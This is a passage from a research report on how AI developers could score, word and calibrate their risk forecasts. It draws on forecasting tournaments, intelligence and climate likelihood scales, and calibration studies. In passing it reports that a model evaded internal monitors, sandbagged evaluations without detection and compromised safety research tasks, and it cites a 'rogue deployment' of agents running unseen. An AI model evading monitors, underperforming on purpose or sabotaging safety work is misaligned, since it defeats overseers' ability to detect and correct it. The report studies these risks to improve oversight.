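A warning can lead to a fix that prevents the warning from coming true. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI responded by monitoring all of Astra's tool use in external deployment. If no sabotage follows, either the danger was small or the monitoring worked. Suppose an assessor gave a serious incident a 30% chance, which persuaded the company to fix the problem, while a complacent colleague gave it 1%. If no incident occurs, the colleague gets the better Brier score, 0.0001 compared with the assessor's 0.09.

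Assessors can avoid this by making forecasts about the version they examined. A tester could then keep a copy without the fix and see whether the failure occurs. Assessors could also forecast what will happen "if the company changes nothing", but that forecast can't be scored if the company changes something.

Comparing two conditional forecasts can also mislead. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to order masks when deaths are high, so a forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still expect more deaths with a mandate. Similarly, incidents may be more common after developers add a filter, because developers add filters when they see signs of danger. Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters to imagine that the policy starts immediately and everything else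 stays the same. That isolates the policy's effect, but only one of the two situations can happen. For moderate risks, a developer could observe both by giving a new filter to a random half of its users.

Undetected harm makes a developer look more accurate than it is. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. If whoever judges a claim of "no serious incidents" relies on the developer's own monitoring, a developer with poor monitoring will score better than one with good monitoring.

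The scorer can correct for missed incidents if the miss rate is known. Suppose planted test cases show that a judge finds half of all incidents and never reports a false one. Let S₁ be the normal penalty if there was an incident and S₀ the penalty if there was none. The scorer applies S₀ when the judge finds nothing and 2S₁ − S₀ when the judge finds an incident. If an incident really happened, the expected penalty is then correct:

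0.5 × (2S₁ − S₀) + 0.5 × S₀ = S₁

A developer that gave an incident a 5% chance would have a corrected Brier score of 0.0025 if the judge found nothing and 1.8025 if the judge found an incident. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2018) uses corrections of this kind to recover ordinary scores on average without knowing the true outcomes. Real sabotage may be much better hidden than the planted cases, which would make the correction too small.

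Good scores on common events may also be weak evidence of accuracy on a rare one. Tetlock and Mellers remark that analysts whose only mistake was missing World War III should not expect public praise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives some evidence from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. By the time of the analysis, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Participants' accuracy on these was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought long-term disasters were.

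Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A developer that always forecast "no serious incident" could build a good record in the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking accuracy on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but treats extending this to long-range questions as an unsolved problem. Forecasts of smaller incidents can show how well assessors understand their models and safeguards, but not whether they are right about how often small incidents lead to catastrophes.

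### Scoring forecasts without a known outcome

When claims are expensive to check, a scorer can check a random sample. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that proper scoring rules still reward honesty as long as there is some chance that someone will check the report. If a developer publishes 100 claims and an outside laboratory tests five at random, each claim's expected penalty is 5% of its usual size, and the honest probability still minimises it. The developer must not know in advance which five the laboratory will choose.

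Random checks do not help with catastrophes. In Lehmann's example, a firm asks an adviser to forecast whether it will go bankrupt and pays the adviser afterwards. A bankrupt firm can't pay, so the adviser does best by reporting a zero chance of bankruptcy. People who forecast a global catastrophe have the same incentive, because a reward would be worth little to them after one.

Peer prediction compares people's answers with each other, so it doesn't need a known outcome. The simplest version rewards people for giving the same answer, which discourages them from using unusual knowledge. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture does better by writing just "lynx", because others probably won't know the exact species. A safety reviewer who noticed a rare flaw would have the same reason to leave it out.

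Reciprocal scoring, the method of Karger and colleagues, asks forecasters with good records to predict the median forecast of a separate group. Suppose a reviewer has a credence of q in a claim and expects the other group's median to be q + b on average, with a variance of v. If the penalty is the squared distance between the reviewer's stated probability p and that median, the expected penalty is:

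(p − q − b)² + v

The reviewer does best by stating q + b, where q is the reviewer's own probability and b is how far the reviewer expects the other group's estimate to differ from it. If the reviewer expects the other group to agree on average, b is zero and the best answer is the honest one. But a reviewer who believes a danger has a 15% chance, and expects the other group to say 5%, does best by also saying 5%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters have little reason to expect such a bias in a group with a strong record. However, nobody has a record of forecasting catastrophic AI risk.

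Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose outcomes would soon be known. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people ten questions about things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases later that month. They told each participant, at random, that bonuses would depend on real outcomes, on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or on chance. The table shows errors in standard deviations from the chance group's average, and more negative numbers mean smaller errors.

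| Basis for the bonus | Participants | Median error of best guesses | Median error across the whole stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring for best guesses and slightly worse for the whole range. Lehmann calls the results very promising but notes that participants predicted a separate panel of superforecasters, whereas the method is meant to have groups predict each other. The panel's own bonuses also depended on real outcomes, which would not be available for unanswerable questions.

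In a second study, two teams of a dozen accurate forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams could not communicate, but their estimates of lives saved in 2020 had a rank correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, the forecasters underestimated the number of deaths. In August 2020 their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths for that year and about 110,000 for 2021. Almost 379,000 people died in 2020, and almost 317,000 more had died by late September 2021. Reciprocal scoring cannot penalise an error that both teams share. In a later anonymous survey, seven of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

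Secret evidence would be a bigger problem in AI safety than it was in these studies. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a useful fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that the whole team will miss it. But if Anthropic shows confidential data to only one group of reviewers, the other group can't find it by searching, so both groups would need the same access.

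The wider evidence for peer prediction is mixed. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) found that scoring forecasters against a substitute for the truth was competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used peer prediction to identify better forecasters without past results, which improved combined forecasts across 14 sets of human data. Lehmann also cites an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues in which scoring people against other forecasters made their judgements of unlikely events more accurate. But after reviewing more than 25 methods, Lehmann concluded that the evidence was still too sparse and weak to recommend them for policy or business, mainly because most are too complicated for participants to understand.

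Results on extinction risk are even harder to interpret. In the 2022 tournament described in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants predicted each other's forecasts. The fifth of superforecasters who were most accurate at this put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the least accurate fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The best predictors may have understood the arguments better, or they may have assumed that others thought as they did, as people often do, and already held views close to the majority's. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, still favour reciprocal scoring for such questions, arguing that even modest gains over one to five years could save a great many lives.

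### Who chooses the claims

A developer that chooses its own claims can fill its record with easy ones and avoid the subjects it understands least. Proper scoring rules do not prevent this, because they reward honesty only about the claims the developer makes.

Outsiders could instead choose the questions that developers forecast. Simula reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic would have had little reason to volunteer a forecast of that ratio. If the Institute had described the test in advance and asked Anthropic to predict a range for the ratio, the result would have shown how well the company understood a weakness in its own model.

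Questions from outsiders would work only if someone independent could judge the answers. Simula found that several of Anthropic's strongest results depended on internal test systems, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. A judge would need access to these, or the questions would have to concern what outsiders can test. Outsiders might also choose only questions likely to embarrass the developer. Both sides could add questions to a list, agree on the resolution criteria, and let a random draw decide which ones the developer must answer, so that neither side controls the subject.

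## Stating likelihood in words, ranges or numbers

Besides wording a claim so that someone can check it, a developer has to state how likely the claim is to be true. Developers mostly use terms such as "very unlikely". In experiments, many readers understood these terms quite differently from how the writers intended, even with a table of definitions one click away.

### How readers interpret likelihood terms

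In March 1951, US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the estimate, answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official's staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

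A similar misunderstanding preceded the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were favourable.

Kent's remedy was a table of five terms with fixed odds, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). An earlier version had 11 terms, but Kent dropped it because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" objected that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found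 general agreement about "probable" and much disagreement about other terms. According to a history published by the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in January 1976 with printing percentages in two of its main product lines.

Experiments on climate reports have since supported the poets' doubts about readers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines its likelihood terms with numbers. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

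The volunteers were in four groups. One saw only the sentences, and another could also open the panel's table of definitions. A third saw the panel's numerical range beside each term, and the fourth saw a narrower range there.

| Term | IPCC definition | Median estimate, words only in the sentence | Median estimate, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
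| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence contained no numbers, the median reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The table of definitions made little difference to how readers interpreted "very unlikely". 52% of readers who could open it gave a range entirely above 10%, compared with 51% of those who had no table. Putting ranges in the sentence itself worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%.

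Double negatives may have caused some of the confusion. Budescu and colleagues had altered four sentences to get enough examples of the "unlikely" terms, and three of these contained double negatives, such as a statement that heat waves were "very unlikely" *not* to become more frequent. But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives probably do not explain the whole result.

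Budescu later repeated the experiment with 25 groups of readers in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the authors intended. Fordham University reported that most of them took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and that adding numbers doubled the rate of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms. Even then, only about 40% of readers gave percentages that matched the definitions. Budescu suggested to Verma, Howgego and Padma, of the news site SciDev.Net, that some people's own opinions about the climate had affected their answers.

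These results matter for Anthropic's August report because its numbered claims use both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Readers of risk reports probably know more about probability than the Illinois volunteers did, but Anthropic does not define either term. The IPCC also warns in its guidance of evidence that people interpret a likelihood term differently when the possible consequences seem more serious, so readers may not take "unlikely" to mean the same probability for a catastrophe as for a minor fault.

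### Two official scales

The IPCC's current definitions of likelihood terms come from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). US intelligence analysts follow ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The directive, *Analytic Standards* (2015), lets them choose between two sets of terms with the same meanings.

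| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely / probable | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% |
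| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% |

The climate panel also allows "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (over 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

The same word can mean different things on the two scales. A US intelligence analyst would call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's categories also overlap, so an author who writes "unlikely" may mean 30% or 0.1%. ICD 203's categories are more informative because they only touch at their edges, but they stop at 1% and 99%. A developer using ICD 203 would have no term for a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. With the IPCC's terms, it could call that risk "exceptionally unlikely", but that term also covers a risk of 1 in a million.

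Multiplying probabilities stated in words makes the result less precise. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and a developer calls each of them "unlikely", assuming that the earlier ones have already happened. Under the IPCC's definition of "unlikely", the combined probability is anywhere from zero to 0.33³, or about 3.6%. Under ICD 203's, it is between 0.2³ and 0.45³, or 0.8% to about 9%. The top of ICD 203's combined range is about 11 times the bottom, compared with 2.25 times for a single "unlikely" event. If the developer had given each event a range of 25–35%, the combined probability would be between 1.6% and 4.3%.

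Anthropic's August calculation also multiplies three factors, and some of its terms, such as "somewhat likely", are on neither scale. A company could easily fix this by printing a range beside each term. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to do so and to let authors narrow the standard range where the data allow, such as by writing "Likely (65%–75%)" when the default is 60–85%. Readers respond to the width of these ranges. In the 2009 experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges typically gave a range 11 percentage points wide for "very likely", compared with 23 points for those who saw the panel's standard ranges.

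### Why the climate panel separates likelihood from confidence

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and the evidence for that figure is excellent. Someone who knows nothing about two boxers might also give each a 50% chance of winning, but a few minutes of research could change that estimate greatly.

The IPCC uses two scales to show this difference. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome. Confidence, which runs from "very low" to "very high", is the authors' judgement of whether a finding is valid, given the evidence and how much experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to treat confidence as a probability, and not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean they do not know. Before 2010, one working group mostly used likelihood while another combined the two scales, according to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010).

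Under the IPCC's 2010 rules, authors should state a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high. With weaker evidence, they give a confidence level or describe the evidence, for example as "limited evidence, medium agreement". Anthropic's February rating of "very low" risk from automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, so it would probably not have qualified for a likelihood term. The IPCC's approach would have made the weakness of the evidence obvious, but it would also have left readers without a probability. People who have to decide whether to release or use a model before better evidence arrives need the assessors' credence, however wide the range, alongside a description of the evidence.

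Keeping the two scales apart is harder than defining them. Friedman and colleagues point to a 2017 US intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, which listed likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgements. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Most readers would take these as a higher and a lower probability. To prevent such confusion, ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that climate authors applied the panel's framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

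Anthropic's labels for risk, such as "very low" and "low", are also the IPCC's labels for confidence. Readers of AI developers' reports could therefore confuse "very low risk", which is reassuring, with "very low confidence", which is a warning. Anthropic's phrase "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" covers both risk and confidence, but separate sentences would make the two harder to confuse.

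### How much accuracy coarse categories lose

Some analysts defend vague terms by arguing that people cannot judge probabilities finely enough for numbers to mean anything. Friedman and colleagues tested this claim with 888,328 forecasts about world politics that 1,832 people made in a US government tournament between 2011 and 2015. They replaced each percentage with the midpoint of a broader category and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became on each of 380 questions. Rounding would not have worsened the scores if the forecasters' finer distinctions had been noise.

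The table shows the average increase in the Brier score. A higher score means less accurate forecasts. The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year.

| Forecasters | Seven ICD 203 categories | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
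| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

A three-category scale corresponds to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and a two-category scale corresponds to phrases like "we judge that", which show only that the author thinks something is more likely than not. The best forecasters lost the most information to coarse categories, so a company that makes all its assessors use coarse terms discards the most from its best ones.

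The largest percentage losses partly reflect how low the superforecasters' scores were to begin with. If a forecaster gives 2% to an event that does not happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25%, the midpoint of the lower of two categories, raises the score to 0.0625, which is 156 times as high. A few such questions can account for most of an average loss. The superforecasters' median loss with two categories was still large, at 142%.

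Where the boundaries fell mattered as much as how many there were. Superforecasters lost far less accuracy with ICD 203's seven categories than with seven equal ones, mainly because the directive has narrow categories near 0% and 100%. A scale for AI risk would need even narrower categories near zero, with boundaries such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

But the study gives less support to precise numbers for very small risks. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts between 0% and 14% to the middle of that range, the median score for all forecasters improved slightly, by 0.5% under the Brier score and 7.5% under the logarithmic score. Many of these forecasters had been too sure that unlikely events would not happen. The same rounding made superforecasters' median Brier score 32% worse. Before readers rely on an assessor's distinction between 1% and 3%, they need evidence that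 the assessor's small probabilities are as good as a superforecaster's. The assessor's education or numeracy would not be enough, because once the researchers had taken forecasting skill into account, education, numeracy and thinking style did not predict who benefited from precision, whereas training, teamwork and the number of questions answered did.

The forecasts were also made, on average, only 76 days before the events were settled. They show that people can judge the likelihood of political events more finely than official terms allow, but not that anyone can do so for catastrophes decades away.

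A former intelligence analyst draws the opposite lesson in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, proposing to reduce ICD 203's seven categories to four. The analyst argues that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and reports having written or edited thousands of assessments, of which only a tiny percentage used the official framework. The tournament results contradict the first argument. The second is stronger, because an official scale doesn't help if analysts ignore it, and most forecasters lose less than 1% of their accuracy even when limited to seven categories.

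Friedman and colleagues also calculated their figures as if readers knew the midpoint of each category, which Budescu's readers did not. Suppose a well-informed forecaster gives an event a 6% chance and calls it "very unlikely", which has a midpoint of 12.5% on the intelligence scale. A reader who uses that midpoint can expect a Brier score 0.004 worse than the forecaster's. A reader who takes the term to mean 33%, as the median reader in Illinois did, can expect a score 0.073 worse, a loss about 17 times as large. Most developers would therefore help readers more by defining their terms where readers will see them than by adding more terms.

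### The dispute over numbers for AI risk

For very small risks, even well-defined terms can be too coarse to guide a decision. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely", for example, covers both a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth $1 billion but might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. At a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, the expected cost is $100 million and the release looks worthwhile, but at 1% the expected cost is $10 billion, which far exceeds the benefits.

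Other words are even less precise about likelihood. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside AI companies "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without people knowing. This is as hard to interpret as "plausible" was in METR's November review of Anthropic. METR may have had no basis for a firmer estimate, and Kent reserved "possible" for that situation.

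Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the available estimates of this risk are guesses. A forecaster can normally justify a probability with records of similar events or with a reliable model of how the event comes about. Nobody has either for human extinction caused by AI, whereas astronomers have both for asteroid impacts, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls as size increases. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and few participants changed their minds over months of discussion.

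Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that people put too much trust in numbers, because they tend to trust a quantified risk more than one described in words. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, makes the same complaint about a public statement by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger had put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. Gold argues that journalists and the public will assume an expert derived such a figure from data, when it comes mostly from personal judgement. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks, but wants people to explain them without numbers.

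A good record on other questions may not help either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never states a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, by the logarithmic score, that this forecaster was worse. The number is so large partly because the two judge different events, and only 1% of those events have a true probability below 1%. A test limited to rare events would need far fewer forecasts. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the estimates were probably too high, by the same calculation as for 300 safety trials without a failure. Developers could test forecasts of small incidents this way, but not forecasts of extinction, so the objection holds for the risk that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss.

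*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a direct reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that people who avoid numbers still make estimates. Calling a risk "negligible" is a claim about its probability, but one too vague for anyone to hold its author to it later. Numbers also let people follow how opinion changes. Metaculus users gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before it began. Between those dates, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Readers could learn much less from that phrase than from the forecasts, though this is a single success chosen after the event, on a question with far more evidence than AI extinction.

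Numbers also let readers find inconsistencies between estimates, as one of Hickman's examples shows, apparently by accident. A sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in a million, but would raise this to 1 in 1,000 after a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, which the sceptic considers 1% likely. These figures cannot all be right, because a 1% chance of reaching 1 in 1,000 already contributes 1 in 100,000 to the total, ten times the sceptic's starting estimate. Nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had written "negligible", "more worrying" and "very unlikely" instead.

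The two sides disagree less about developers' own reports than about public policy. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing government policy on these probabilities, but accept that forecasts may be useful to companies. By that standard, a developer can reasonably use numbers when deciding whether to release a model. Publishing them is more contentious because governments also read risk reports.

A range with stated reasons would meet some of the objections. A developer might write: "Our assessors put the yearly chance of a catastrophe between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The lower estimates assume that our monitoring would catch sabotage. The higher ones allow a 10% chance that it would not. None is based on observed catastrophes." This avoids false precision and makes clear that the figures are judgements. Critics could also dispute something specific, such as the 10%. Mastrandrea and colleagues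 ask climate authors for a similar "traceable account" of the evidence behind each finding.

The developer would have to explain whether the range covers every assessor's best guess or one person's uncertainty, since the two can differ greatly. If the highest acceptable risk lies inside the range, readers will at least know that the company's evidence does not settle the decision. A range also does not create a track record where none exists. Gold might still object that journalists would quote the highest figure in headlines and drop the explanation. That could well happen, but journalists also repeat "very low" without explanation, and readers then have no range to go back to.

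### When more uncertainty means more risk

Greater uncertainty alone could justify Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" if the risk level measures the overall probability of a catastrophe, averaged over all the values the company considers possible. More doubt in both directions can raise that average, as a 5% doubt did in the earlier example of a developer's yearly risk, by an amount that depends on how the doubt is spread. It should leave the company's best guess unchanged, so it would not justify the move if the level measures that guess.

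In the illustration below, the assessors' best guess is always a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and they become less sure of it.

| | Lower value (25% credence) | Best guess (50% credence) | Higher value (25% credence) | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| After | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 26 in 10,000 |

The overall risk rises more than eightfold, even though the assessors extended the range by a factor of ten in both directions. This is because multiplying a small number by ten adds far more to the average than dividing it by ten removes. If they had widened the range by equal amounts, say from 0.5–1.5 in 10,000 to 0–2 in 10,000, the average would have stayed at 1 in 10,000. Doubt about whether a model can evade safeguards usually widens the range by a factor rather than a fixed amount, because assessors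 could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

Anthropic's August report defines risk as expected harm, which is an average, so greater uncertainty is a legitimate reason for a higher rating. Without numerical boundaries between the levels, nobody can judge whether the greater uncertainty justified raising the rating a full level.

The change should also be reversible. Suppose research will soon show which of the three values in the "after" row is correct. There is a 25% chance that the estimate will rise to 1 in 100, and a 75% chance that it will fall to 1 in 10,000 or less. A company that raises its rating because of uncertainty should therefore expect to lower it more often than not after learning more. If its ratings rise with each surprise and rarely fall, the earlier ones probably didn't account for enough uncertainty.

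An average can hide as much as a best guess does. In the "after" row, about 98% of the overall risk comes from a possibility the assessors consider only 25% likely. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution. The average is still the right figure for calculating expected harm, but the distribution shows which possibility most needs investigation. When analysts change a judgement, ICD 203 requires them to explain what new information or reasoning led to the change. A developer could meet that standard by publishing its best guess and its overall estimate for both dates.

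## Whether calibration training works and carries over to new subjects

If an assessor's "5%" claims come true a quarter of the time, replacing "very unlikely" with "5%" only makes the mistake look more precise. Psychologists have tested for decades whether training can prevent such errors. A few hours of training often reduces overconfidence, and sometimes less than an hour is enough, but people who improve at one kind of judgement frequently show no improvement at another.

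### Early experiments and weather forecasters

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained 24 people in two experiments. In the longer one, participants gave probabilities for 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback on their calibration after every session. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The shorter, three-session experiment had the same result. The improvement carried over modestly to several other probability tasks and not at all to two others.

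Weather forecasters are the usual example of good calibration outside the laboratory. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, list them with racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as exceptions to the usual overconfidence, and note that all three groups get timely feedback. A forecaster who gives tomorrow a 70% chance of rain learns the outcome within a day and makes hundreds of similar forecasts a year. This is weaker evidence for the effect of feedback than an experiment would be, because weather forecasters also have good physical models and long records of past weather. AI safety assessors have neither, and they may never learn whether an AI model could have replaced a weapons expert.

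### An hour of training in the Good Judgment Project

The largest experiments took place in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups competed to forecast world events. After two years, one of them, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead that the agency stopped funding the other four. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) credits the project's accuracy to training, teamwork and "tracking", which meant grouping the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams.

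In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured the effect of the training over all four years. They randomly assigned volunteers, most of whom had graduate degrees, to an online course of up to an hour or to no training. The course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, revise forecasts as evidence arrived, and watch for common biases. Participants then chose which of the year's 100 to 150 questions to answer, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The table halves the published Brier scores, which use the original formula, to match the scale this report uses for yes-or-no claims.

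| Tournament year | Untrained forecasters | Trained forecasters | Untrained Brier score | Trained Brier score | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 152 | 119 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 194 | 205 | 0.195 | 0.17 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 116 | 97 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 0.19 | 0.175 | 7% |

This is good evidence that a short course can improve forecasts for months afterwards, but it does not show which part of the course caused the improvement. In the first year, another 113 people took a different course, modelled on the training that intelligence analysts receive, and did just as well (an 11% improvement). The comparison group had no training, so some of the benefit may have come from extra encouragement to think hard.

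Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often. In the third year they made 4.27 forecasts per question, compared with 1.90 for untrained forecasters. Chang and colleagues found that these extra revisions accounted for part of the training's benefit in the first and third years. System card writers usually state their confidence once, at release, so they would miss that part of the benefit unless they published updates.

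In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the course's ten principles they had used. Those who said they had compared the event with similar past events made the most accurate forecasts, while the principles about political knowledge were not linked to better accuracy. An AI safety assessor could make a similar comparison by asking how often outside testers had contradicted a company's claims about its earlier models. But this is only a correlation, and better forecasters may have been more likely to use comparisons.

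### Calibration, discrimination and teamwork

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined confidence in the same project, using 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without training. They then compared the probabilities people gave to the outcomes they thought most likely with how often those outcomes occurred.

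| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training worked mainly by making people less confident. Among people who worked alone, it lowered average confidence by 1.4 points and raised the share of correct forecasts by 0.8 points. Teamwork mainly made people more accurate. Among untrained people, it raised the share of correct forecasts by 2.2 points and slightly increased confidence.

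These changes in average confidence are too small to explain the whole improvement in Brier scores. Overconfidence of 4.3 points at every confidence level would add about 0.0018 (0.043²) to forecasters' scores, and overconfidence of 2.0 points would add 0.0004. The difference is about 0.0014, while Chang and colleagues found improvements of 0.01 to 0.025. Errors at particular confidence levels can be larger than the average, so better calibration may have contributed more than this. But much of the gain probably came from better discrimination, which Chang and colleagues also credit to the training.

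Even the untrained individuals were much better calibrated than people in most laboratory studies, where confidence typically exceeds accuracy by about nine points. They all received regular Brier scores and could see their rank among other forecasters. The experiment therefore shows only what training adds for people who already get feedback.

Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in calibration between people in their first, second and third years of experience. People who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not reliably better calibrated on it either. A developer should therefore not assume that its most senior assessors state the most accurate probabilities.

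The most confident forecasts were the least trustworthy. Forecasts made at 100% came true 84% of the time, while those made at 95% came true 90% of the time. This drop in accuracy near 100% appeared in all four groups, so neither training nor teamwork removed it. It was largest for forecasts made soon after a question opened. Developers likewise make their release statements before most of the evidence about how people will use or misuse the model is available.

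Unlike teams in a company, these teams were made up of strangers who met only online and had no shared task except accuracy. Moore and colleagues suspect this is why discussion did not make them more overconfident, though it had that effect in some earlier studies. People who have worked on a model together for months, and who need to get along afterwards, may be less willing to challenge each other.

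### Selecting good forecasters

The project's elite teams owed much of their success to selection. Forecasters with the best results in one year often owe part of them to luck, so their results should normally fall back towards the average in the next. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that the superforecasters' results did not fall back this way in two consecutive years. But they had also begun to work with other excellent forecasters, so their later scores reflect both their talent and the benefits of working together.

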